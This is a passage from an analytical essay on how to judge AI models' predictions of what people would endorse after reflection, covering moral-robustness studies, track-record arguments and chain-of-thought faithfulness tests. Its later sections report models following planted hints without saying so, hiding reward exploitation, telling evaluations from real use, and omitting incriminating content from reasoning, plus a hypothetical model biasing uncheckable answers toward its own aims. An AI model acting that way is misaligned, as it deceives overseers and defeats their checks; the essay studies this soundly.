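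In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties shifted answers the most (12 points), whereas most models shifted the most when the benefits were explicit. How often a model agreed with people on the unedited dilemmas was a poor predictor of how closely its shifts matched theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on half of the unedited dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only .09 to .40, depending on the type of change. A small open model that matched people on 35% had correlations as high as .61.

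That would make good predictions of present opinion weaker evidence that a model can predict how opinion changes. But the survey is too small to settle the question. If it divided its participants evenly among the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 people judged each version, and the measured shift for a single dilemma could be off by more than 20 points by chance alone. Even perfect predictions would correlate weakly with data that noisy.

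Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, made the opposite kind of edit. They had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories and asked again. The number of features listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o-mini, which gave near-identical ratings to different sentences, would also look stable on a test like this.

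Another weakness is that Kilov and colleagues compared the lists with a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and such programs can miss moral differences. Zhu and Lazar, who take a favorable view of current models, warn in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that two points can score as similar and still differ.

Listing the same features doesn't guarantee the same verdict either, and the verdict is what matters for an endorsement prediction. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which irrelevant emotional passages moved models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Kilov and colleagues took their emotional stories from that study. The two findings are compatible, because a model can name the same features twice and weigh them differently each time.

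Researchers can also keep the information and remove only the cue. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave models dilemmas that either stated a person's demographic identity or left the model to infer it. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the label was missing, and the effect persisted when the model inferred the identity correctly. The models had the same information in both versions, so some of their fairness depended on the label. The effect is modest, but testing only the labeled versions would have missed it, and it changed which models ranked as safest.

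Recent models therefore do much better than they would if they relied only on surface cues, but cues still affect their answers in these tests. None of the 2026 studies tests a forecast of what people will think after learning something. That would require the pair of fact sheets and two hundred real readers.

### Good answers for unknown reasons

In a *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). They use the term *facsimile problem* for the general difficulty that a model's answers can look like the result of moral reasoning when another process produced them, such as reproducing patterns from its training text. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), summarizing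 their argument, explains that nothing in the design of a language model rules this out.

Their remedy is adversarial testing, which looks for cases where a facsimile would fail. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, describes the method. The questions have to be new, since models have probably seen the standard ones along with commentary on the answers. One of the group's examples uses artificial insemination to create a very unusual family tree. Testers also change one detail at a time, including some that matter and some that don't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers repeat each question in several formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

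Lazar thinks current models are closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe (*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*). He also worked on both of the more favorable 2026 studies, so those results aren't independent of his view. Haas and colleagues object that good answers on familiar questions can't establish moral competence. They don't claim that models lack it because they are language models.

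Predicting endorsement isn't quite the same as being morally competent, and the difference affects which tests are fair. Real people are swayed by things that shouldn't matter, such as who speaks first. If an irrelevant story about a sick child shifts the two hundred people's views by ten points, a good prediction of that weekend has to shift by ten points too, and a test that penalizes any response to irrelevant details would wrongly fail it. Predictions should be judged against what people do when they read the same edited text, which is why Schröder and colleagues' use of human raters matters so much.

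That standard isn't available for deep idealization. Irrelevant influences may fade as people reflect, and a predictor should then respond to them less and less. But some may persist because, for instance, an early speaker affects which questions people go on to study, and a predictor that ignored those influences would be wrong.

### Rivals that agree on every test

Suppose a model passes all these tests. Its predictions change when one word reverses the meaning of the fact sheet, stay the same when only the wording changes, and get much worse when the researchers delete the facts. It also succeeds with facts that the graduates had never heard, so it can't be following their views. These results rule out many ways the model might have been right by accident.

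Editing the fact sheets does not rule out every alternative explanation. Two predictors could both match the facts on the sheet to each person's reasons but differ in how they weigh those reasons over time. One assumes that people will always give each reason the weight they give it now. The other assumes that the weight people give to animal pain grows by 10% for every year they spend studying the question. That growth comes to about a twentieth of one percent over a weekend and less than one percent over a month, far too little to show up in a survey of two hundred people. Weekend tests therefore can't distinguish the two predictors, however someone edits the fact sheets, even though their predictions could be far apart after enough years of study.

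Da Pelo and colleagues make the same point about Centaur, arguing that many different internal organizations can produce the same outputs. Editing can't rule out either of the two predictors, because they differ only on cases outside the checkable range.

People who spend years on a question often come to care about different things, so the predictor with fixed weights may be the less plausible account of people even if it is simpler. Someone who trusts results might still favor it, since scientists usually prefer the simpler theory when the evidence fits two equally well. That preference is sensible when there is no other reason to favor the more complicated theory, but here the change in what people care about is such a reason.

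## Deciding whether evidence about the process is needed

Finding out how a model arrives at its predictions is slow and may fail, so an assessor would like to know when results alone are enough. The best arguments for relying on results come from medicine, computer simulation and the licensing of professionals. In those fields, people usually learn eventually whether a result was right, but nobody learns whether a prediction about long reflection was right, so the arguments may not apply to it.

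### Medicines nobody can explain

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century without being sure why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended such practices and argued that doctors should also accept opaque AI systems if careful trials support them. Engineers can explain why a bridge will bear its load because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors know far fewer, and trials have sometimes contradicted the accepted explanation of a treatment, so London trusts a careful trial over a plausible account of how a treatment works. He cites Aristotle's observation that someone who knows from experience that chicken is healthy may get better results than someone who knows only that lean meat is healthy.

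If hospitals insist on simpler systems that they can explain, and those systems miss more illnesses, the preference harms patients. London calls such a blanket preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against this charge.

London discusses a neural network that estimated how likely pneumonia patients were to die. It rated patients with asthma as safer than average. This was correct for patients receiving the usual care, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the same estimates to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a less accurate model whose weights doctors could see and adjust. London concludes instead that hospitals should use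 a system only for the specific decisions for which tests have shown it to be accurate.

By that rule, a record of predicting what people would value after a weekend of reflection isn't enough to justify relying on predictions about ten years of study. These are different uses, just as estimating who will die under the usual care is different from deciding who needs care, and nobody can run a trial to test the ten-year predictions. Doctors do go beyond their trials when they give a drug tested on fifty-year-olds to a frail patient of eighty-five, but they see that patient again within a week and can change the dose.

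The pneumonia case also shows that evidence other than outcomes can be useful. The danger couldn't be seen from the network's accuracy score. Recognizing it took knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, which concerns where the data came from and doesn't require looking inside the network.

### Reliable in a similar situation

A computer simulation may run through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, ask how scientists can be justified in believing its results. Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that scientists are justified if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso today is a reason to expect another tomorrow if a reliable machine made it, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

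But a reliable process only supports expectations about similar situations, and a record of predicting what people value after a weekend of reflection can't show whether ten years of study is similar enough.

Durán and Formanek, however, name four sources of reliability, and past results are only one of them. This list is the most useful part of their account here, although each source gives less support to a language model than to a simulation.

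One source is a pair of checks called verification and validation. Verification establishes that a program correctly solves the mathematical model scientists wrote down beforehand. Before training a chatbot, nobody wrote down equations for how people change their minds, so there is nothing to verify the chatbot against. Validation compares results with measurements, as a track record does. But in a standard account that Durán and Formanek quote, validation also includes extending the model to the conditions in which people will use it and estimating whether it will be accurate enough there. For a deep prediction, that extension is the step in dispute.

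Another source of evidence is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several models with different structures, check whether they give the same result, and then look for the shared structure that produces it. An assessor could put the ten-year question to AI models from six companies. Agreement would be some evidence for their answer, but companies train their models on much of the same text, and all six models in the Shin-Kori study ended up favoring a halt to construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. Looking for the shared structure would help show whether the agreement is good evidence, but that requires studying how the models work.

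The remaining sources are a method's history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. A method's history can include the records of several models. If forecasters in other fields had often trained a system on short-term changes and found that it also predicted changes over a decade, that would count in the method's favor. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself, because an expert's view can be idiosyncratic. They also require each source to be reliable itself, and admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends.

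Durán has since extended the account from simulations to algorithms generally, as an alternative to justifying algorithms by showing how they compute their outputs. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on Durán's account, argues that people who would be responsible for the consequences of an error can't simply assume that a system's results are correct. An assessor who can't look inside a model can still ask what data its developers used, what they rewarded it for in training, and how well similar methods have worked elsewhere.

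### Licensing a surgeon

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, make the strongest recent case against requiring people to understand how a system works before they use it. They agree that evidence about a system's internals is valuable, but think it is a fallacy to make it the decisive condition. A surgeon gets a license without anyone having a theory of how her mind works. She has to show competence in a defined role, hospitals monitor her results, patients can sue her, and the authorities can revoke her license.

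They propose six conditions for using AI in fields such as medicine or credit, and a system must meet all six to pass. Predictions about the pigs would fare roughly as follows against these conditions.

| Condition | Weekend of discussion | Ten years of study |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to a defined use | Yes | Yes |
| Independently checkable | Yes, within days | Not before the decision |
| Monitored after release | Yes | No errors to observe in time |
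| Someone is accountable | Yes | Yes |
| Open to challenge by those affected | Yes | Partly, since people may reject an accurate prediction |
| Revocable | Yes, after too many misses | No misses to trigger it |

The argument therefore doesn't support trusting a deep prediction based on results. Konrad and colleagues say that knowledge of the mechanism is unnecessary when people can independently check the outputs. Without such a check, they wouldn't let the system act by itself, though a named person could still use it as an aid. Their rule is in one way stricter than the view that puts mechanism first. Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another, so they wouldn't let a model act alone on a prediction of what people would value after ten years of study, even if people completely understood how it worked.

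That may be too strict for some decisions. Suppose the city has to decide this year whether to fund the pig laboratory, and wants to respect what its citizens would come to think. If it refuses to use the model, it is left with its officials' guesses, which nobody can check either. The city is therefore choosing between two uncheckable predictions, and evidence about how each was produced is one of the few things that could help it choose.

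The comparison with surgeons also assumes some knowledge of the process. Exams and supervised practice show how a surgeon acquired her skill, and we know a great deal about people in general, so nobody tests whether she operates differently after the hospital changes its name. But GPT-6-luna's simulated citizens changed their initial views when the researchers gave the nuclear plant an invented name. Konrad and colleagues themselves stress that AI systems can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. They cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on another that looked similar.

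Institutions also correct fewer errors than the argument might suggest. Konrad and colleagues report that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States (9%) had documents describing a forward-looking study of how the device performed once in use. They treat this as a gap to close, but it also means that people may not notice a failure even when they could.

Konrad and colleagues concede that evidence about a model's internals is necessary when it is the only reliable signal, as it may be for detecting a hidden aim to deceive. They add that it still wouldn't be sufficient, partly because a model can represent a danger internally and leave it out of its answer.

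### The textbook and the alibi

The distinction between output-focused and process-focused evaluation comes from Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay about using AI to do research on AI safety. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its claims and try to follow them, which is output-focused. She can instead consider the authors' reputation and the peer review, which is process-focused and the only option for most of us.

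Usually evidence about the output and evidence about the process are mixed. In Carlsmith's other example, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. These features of the output are evidence only because the investigator also thinks that Bob couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent it, so the same story would be much weaker evidence.

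A language model may predict in detail what two hundred people will think after ten years of study, down to which argument persuades whom in the fourth year. That detail would be impressive from someone who had run several such studies. But a model can write equally detailed accounts of ten incompatible futures in a minute or two, so the detail is hardly evidence that its prediction is accurate.

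Carlsmith holds that process-focused evaluation becomes more important as output checks get weaker, and especially if they disappear. He describes it as working out how a system will generalize from tasks people can evaluate to tasks they can't. His notion of process evidence is therefore wider than knowledge of how a system works, and includes experiments on its behavior as well as attempts to see what is happening inside it.

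One such experiment trains a model on easy problems and tests it on harder ones that people can still check. For endorsement predictions, developers could train a model only on results from fact sheets and test it on results from weekend sessions, then train a second copy on both and test it on month-long courses. If accuracy stays high in both tests, that is better evidence that predictions about a three-month course will be accurate than an equally good record from a model trained on all of these depths of reflection, because each test used a depth missing from the training data.

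Carlsmith thinks that studying behavior can be extremely powerful even without much insight into a model's internals, so long as the model isn't manipulating the evidence. That condition is demanding. Konrad and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use nearly as well as people could. The distinction is even easier with endorsement predictions, because nobody can check an answer about unlimited reflection, and that is obvious from the question. A model with aims of its own could honestly predict what people would endorse after a weekend of reflection but bias its answers about unlimited reflection toward those aims, and testing it on more weekends wouldn't reveal the bias.

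Honesty doesn't make a model safe to rely on either. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone can still produce convincing but badly wrong research. If developers train it on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. Similarly, if people reward a model for predictions that sound wise, it might learn to sound wise without accurately predicting what people would value after long reflection.

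Bowkis and colleagues also point out that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task on which they can't evaluate performance. They say researchers can either learn to understand generalization well enough to predict it or get better at evaluating the real task. Longer experiments on real people would help with evaluation, but only up to the length of the longest experiment. For longer reflection, the assessor needs to understand why the model's success should carry over.

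Many separate pieces of evidence may also help less than they seem to. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be right or wrong about the ten years, and the model then passes ten tests. Each pass is three times as likely if the model is right than if it is wrong. If the tests are independent, the odds in its favor become 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. But the tests may all depend on the assumption that what people do over a month is a guide to what they do over ten years. If there is still a 40% chance that this assumption is false, in which case the tests have no bearing on the question, the probability that the model is right is only about 80% (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), or odds of 4 to 1. An eleventh test that depends on the same assumption would make almost no difference.

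### Choosing a method by its record elsewhere

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, describes a more ambitious use of track records, proposed by Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable AIs that reason in different ways. For example, some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple general principles. The developers would find out which way of reasoning does best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust it on philosophical questions, where the answers can't be checked.

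Bentham's Bulldog expects the task to be easier if moral truth depends on our own attitudes, because we can verify what we would care about in other circumstances. We can verify what people would value after reading a fact sheet, but not what they would value after ten years of study. He also grants that good reasoning on checkable questions may differ from good reasoning on uncheckable ones. Someone who is very good at fitting simple theories to data might still start from the wrong moral intuitions.

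A reader's comment on Forethought's site, where the piece appeared, suggests that besides extrapolating from an AI's right answers, we can ask whether its rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. This lets people criticize a method before any outcome is known. It needs some care with predictions of what people would endorse, though, because a predictor also has to account for influences that affect people but shouldn't.

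### Recognizing a moral expert

Philosophers had already noticed a version of this problem with people who claim to be moral experts, and Michael Cholbi named it the credentials problem in 2007. Anyone can judge a weather forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the weather, but there seems to be nothing similar to compare moral advice with. A layperson could work through the moral question herself to check the adviser's answer, but if she could do that reliably, she wouldn't need the adviser.

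In 2008, Sarah McGrath drew a further consequence from the lack of an independent check. In her view, if two people disagree and only the disagreement itself gives any reason to think one of them is more likely to be mistaken, neither knows the answer. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, McGrath (2011) considered people's reluctance to defer on moral questions. Most people happily take an expert's word on geography but find it odd to accept that experiments on pigs are wrong because somebody said so. This is puzzling for anyone who thinks morality is a matter of fact in the way geography is.

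One reply is that moral advice can be checked independently by what happens to the people who follow it. If they say their lives have gone better, that counts in the adviser's favor. Similarly, a city could act on a model's prediction and see whether its citizens come to regret the policy. This would catch some bad predictions, but people get used to things, so their contentment after five years wouldn't prove that they would have endorsed the policy after thinking it through. Cholbi has since argued that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on which moral theory one accepts. Two people who disagree about morality may therefore disagree about whether the adviser's clients are better off.

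*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers McGrath's puzzle differently. On this account, the suspicion comes from deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than we are, and would arise on any subject. It would then be perfectly reasonable to defer to a model about next month's weekend if it has regularly predicted better than we have. But the same model may be no better placed than we are to know what people would value after unlimited reflection.

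An endorsement predictor has an advantage over the moral expert because it predicts what people would approve of, and even someone who rejects every moral theory can check that against a survey. This advantage holds only for predictions that can be checked. A deep prediction faces almost the same credentials problem as the moral expert, because anyone who had completed the ten years of study could say whether the prediction was right but would no longer need it.

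McGrath's point about disagreement suggests how evidence about the process could help. The toy program that follows the graduates' views and the one that follows people's reasons had equal records but disagreed about the ten years. If we discovered that the first ignores people's reasons altogether, we would have grounds to distrust it without already knowing which prediction is right.

### When results are enough

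An assessor can rely on results alone when the prediction resembles the checked cases in its depth of reflection, its subject and the people involved, and when someone will discover a mistake in time to correct it. A prediction about next month's weekend in the same city qualifies if the model has beaten a sensible baseline and passed tests with edited fact sheets. The harm a single error could do also matters. An error by a face-recognition system can send an innocent person to prison, even if the system is highly accurate on average.

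A three-month course is slightly outside the record. If error rates have stayed level and the model has succeeded at depths of reflection missing from its training data, the city could be justified in using the prediction for a decision it can reverse. The assessor should still say that this is an extrapolation.

An assessor needs evidence about the process when explanations that fit the track record equally well disagree about the case at hand, and nobody will learn in time which is right. This is normally true of predictions about ten years of study or unlimited reflection. The evidence has to favor one of the explanations. For example, one predictor might give animal pain a fixed weight, while another increases that weight by 10% for each year of study, making it about 2.6 times as heavy after ten years. It wouldn't help to learn that a model "considers animal welfare", because both predictors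 do. But if the model's prediction shifts against animal experiments as the specified period of study gets longer, with everything else held constant, that would count against the fixed weight.

The evidence also has to come from the model's work on the deep question itself. A model might work from people's reasons when asked about a weekend of reflection but fall back on its own opinion when asked about ten years, as seemed to happen in the long-term estimates that Fulay and colleagues collected. And even if a model turns out to give animal pain more weight with every year of study, the assessor still needs separate evidence that people do the same.

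Without such evidence, a named official can still weigh the prediction as one argument among several. The official would do well to choose the decision that is easiest to undo if the two hundred later disagree.

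## Checking whether the stated reasoning produced the prediction

The explanation that comes with a prediction is the easiest evidence to get about how a model reached it. When someone asks a current model what the two hundred adults would think after ten years of study, it usually writes out some reasoning before it answers. It might write that 90 of the 120 people who now accept experiments on pigs do so because patients need them, that laboratory-grown tissue will replace pigs within a few years, and that two-thirds of those 90 will then change their minds, leaving 60 people who still accept the experiments. A city official can dispute these steps, which she couldn't do if the model gave only the number 60. But she also needs to know whether the model used these steps to reach 60.

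### What makes reasoning faithful

The reasoning about tissue is plausible, since each step makes sense and the steps lead to the number, but readers can't tell from the text whether that reasoning produced the answer. The model might have settled on 60 at once, perhaps because its own default view is against the experiments, and then written a plausible justification. People do this too, and a model can misdescribe even how it added two numbers.

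Stated reasoning can also produce the prediction and still leave out something that affected it. Suppose the model reads in the description of the group that an animal charity paid for the survey. Because of that detail, it assumes that two-thirds of the 90 people change their minds, rather than half, and predicts 60 instead of 75. The written steps produced the 60, but they leave out the charity.

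Reasoning is faithful if it caused the answer and omits nothing that mattered to the answer. Faithful reasoning can still be implausible or bad. If a model writes that objections will fade because pigs feel no pain, and bases its prediction on that claim, its reasoning is faithful even though the claim is false. Knowing this would help the official, because she could then disregard the prediction.

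### Planting a hint

Researchers usually look for omissions in a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line that favors a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). If the model switches to (A), the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

The widest recent use of this test is *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on work done at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) It covers thirty models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic had reported that its newer models rarely followed such hints, which made the test uninformative. The post found that every model still followed them, though newer Claude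 models did so less than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed incorrect hints most often, and their reasoning rarely acknowledged it. However, OpenAI, Google and now Anthropic release only summaries of their newest models' reasoning, so some of the omissions may come from the summaries. The post states about 85% confidence in its basic conclusions.

Another of its findings matters more for endorsement predictions. In all thirty models, the reasoning acknowledged a hint more often when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is misleading, because the researchers could show a correct hint only on questions that a model had got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without any help. When the researchers dropped the questions where this happened, the median gap shrank to 19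 points, but every model still had one.

Like correct hints, surface cues usually point to the right answer, so models' written reasoning may be least informative about these cues. That is an extrapolation from exam questions, but an assessor shouldn't conclude that a model didn't use a cue just because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

Exact rates are available for models that anyone can download, because researchers can read their full reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve of these models on 498 exam questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Hints in the text changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of those cases, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.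 The rate also varied with the kind of hint.

| Planted hint | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

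The two hints with the lowest rates are the most likely to appear in real requests for endorsement predictions. A city that asks for a new forecast will often include last year's, or an expert's opinion. Researchers could test the influence of these hints by adding a note that an earlier forecast was 150. If the model's prediction then rises from 60 to 100 while its reasoning still discusses only patients and tissue, the reasoning has left out the note, which raised the prediction by 40 people.

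The official would miss even more if she read only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. When a model followed a misleading hint, the words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B followed such hints 819 times and never mentioned them in its answers. The word search is crude, though, because it counts ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation" as acknowledgments of some hints and misses paraphrases.

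These experiments build on earlier ones that Young summarizes. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models' explanations didn't mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, introduced the six kinds of hint that later studies adapted. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models' unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than their faithful reasoning, so a long explanation isn't a sign of honesty. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

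### One model, three percentages

Chen and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%, but Young's was 74.8%. Some of this gap may come from Young's more explicit hints or from updates to the model. Young also scored the same reasoning by searching for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, which gave 94.8%. Young's two figures differ only because of the scoring method.

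The Redwood researchers couldn't reproduce the 39% either, at least not with a modern judge. Claude 3 Opus, a judge from an earlier generation, gave much lower scores than Claude Opus 4.8 for the same reasoning, and came close to the original figure. In the post's examples of their disagreements, both judges agreed that the reasoning mentioned the hint but disagreed about whether the answer depended on it. A judge can't settle that causal question just by reading the reasoning more carefully.

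Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, concludes that faithfulness isn't an objective property of a model that one could report as a single number. The scoring method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the twelve models by Young's phrase search and panel, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. An assessor who reads that a model is "75% faithful" therefore needs to know which hints the researchers planted and how they scored faithfulness.

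Some researchers also doubt that leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that models mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The paper suggests that a missing hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete, since a short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network. It also reports that a hint can change the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. In the pig example, the charity does this by changing the assumed rate from one-half to two-thirds, which then changes the number. That makes the omission look less like deception, but the official still needs to know about the charity because it accounts for 15 of the people who supposedly change their minds.

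### Cutting the reasoning short and changing a step

Researchers can test whether the stated reasoning caused the answer by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this by cutting models' reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

In the pig example, researchers could stop the model just after it writes that 90 people accept the experiments for the patients' sake, and ask for its prediction immediately. If it still predicts 60, the steps about tissue and changed minds probably weren't needed to reach that number. Researchers could also change "two-thirds" to "one-third" in the reasoning and have the model continue from there. Only 30 people would then change their minds, so the prediction should rise from 60 to 90. If it stays at 60, the written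 arithmetic didn't determine the answer.

Both tests can mislead. A model may work out the remaining steps without writing them down, in which case the full reasoning could still be an accurate account. A model may also sensibly correct an obvious mistake, which isn't a sign of unfaithfulness. The researchers should therefore make a change that nothing else in the prompt contradicts, such as altering the two-thirds rate.

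Recent results suggest that the last part of a long piece of reasoning often has little effect on the answer. Young cites Ye and colleagues (2026), who found that text after roughly the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning influences the answer less and less. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing as if they were still working it out.

Written reasoning seems more trustworthy when a model can't do the task without it. Dhoot tested eleven models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* and found that they followed simple hints without saying so, but hardly followed hints that required calculation. This should reassure anyone who worries that a model could carry out a complicated plan without writing any of it down. It helps less with endorsement predictions, because a model can produce a number like 60 without any written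 work.

The written reasoning of future models may also be less revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over the content of its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Moral reasons and moral choices

Most of these experiments use exam questions. On moral questions, researchers have mainly looked at whether the stated reasons fit the choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models six dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. A judge model sorted their reasoning into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The judge model placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for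 people.

The models' reasons and choices matched fairly well overall. But several models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, combined high-stage reasons with choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. Kasat and colleagues think models have learned from training to talk like morally mature people but haven't developed as people do.

That may be right, but the experiment can't show what caused the choices, because nobody altered the reasoning to see whether the choices would change. The mismatch is also hard to interpret, because Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their actions, and someone at any stage might steal the drug or refuse to. A good match wouldn't prove much either, because a model that chose first and then wrote reasons to fit would also produce one.

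*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) came closer to a causal test by comparing advice written with and without reasoning. For 4,941 situations in which someone wants advice, GPT-4o rated whether the adviser should encourage or discourage each of ten values, such as security and achievement. It then wrote its advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of reasoning. Agreement between the values it had endorsed and those in its advice fell from 0.451 without reasoning to 0.422 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30. Agreement also fell for small Llama and Qwen models on 500 of the situations, but it rose for Gemini-3-Flash, from 0.477 to 0.498.

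Since the situations were the same both times, the request for reasoning must have changed the advice. The experiment doesn't show which part of the reasoning changed it, or that the advice got worse. Thinking about a particular case can give someone good reason to depart from values they endorsed earlier, and endorsement predictions are about such changes.

Rakshit and colleagues also found that GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It may have considered and rejected them, or the reasoning may have had little effect on the advice. When the researchers corrected the reasoning and generated new advice from it, agreement improved less than when they rewrote the advice directly. This suggests the advice depends only weakly on the reasoning, though rewriting the advice was always the easier way to make it match.

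Newer models also change their arguments between the reasoning and the answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* compared the reasoning models wrote before a moral verdict with the justification they gave readers afterwards. Each of the eight models with readable reasoning switched to a different type of argument in its justification for at least one dilemma in five. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how often these models had reasoned from consequences. However, the study compared two written texts, and the verdict may not have come from the arguments in either.

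### A test for the pig prediction

Researchers can test an endorsement prediction more directly, even when it concerns what people would endorse after ten years of study. They tell the model that laboratory-grown tissue will prove as good as a pig during those years, and that the city pays for the laboratory. The model predicts that 60 people will still accept the experiments. Its reasoning relies on the tissue and includes the claim that it makes no difference who pays.

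The researchers then change one fact at a time. In one version, the tissue does not work, so the 90 people keep their reason for accepting the experiments and the prediction should rise to about 120. In the other, a drug company pays for the laboratory, and the prediction should stay near 60. The results might look like this.

| Prediction if the tissue fails | Prediction if a drug company pays | Likely meaning |
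|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | The prediction depends on the tissue and not on who pays, as the reasoning says |
| 120 | 45 | The reasoning reports one thing that mattered but wrongly dismisses another |
| 60 | 60 | The number didn't come from the reasoning about tissue |
| 60 | 45 | The reasoning is wrong about both facts |

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers should run each version many times. If the predictions typically vary by about 8 people and they run each version 50 times, a difference of more than 3 people between two averages is probably not due to chance.

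They also need to allow for the effects of wording. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports a similar experiment on decisions. In one of its three scenarios, a model that monitors an industrial site must decide whether to stop a chemical leak although its instructions are to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times. Coherent decisions would stay the same across paraphrases and, if they changed as the stakes rose, would change in only one direction. None of the nine models met this standard in all three scenarios, and paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. The pig test should include a few paraphrases that leave every fact unchanged. If those shift the prediction by 15 people, a drop from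 60 to 45 doesn't show that the prediction depends on who pays.

A prediction that stays at 60 when the tissue fails also needs further checking. The model may have switched to another reason that happens to lead to the same number, such as growing concern about the pigs' pain. That reason would probably appear in the new reasoning, and the researchers could then remove both reasons at once.

Even the best result, 120 and 60, covers only the facts that somebody thought to change, so the animal charity could still have influenced the prediction. It also doesn't prove that the written steps produced the prediction, since the model could have responded to the news about tissue directly and written the steps separately. Researchers could test this by changing "two-thirds" to "one-third" in the reasoning, but not if a company releases only a summary, or an encrypted version, as OpenAI did with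 GPT-5.4.

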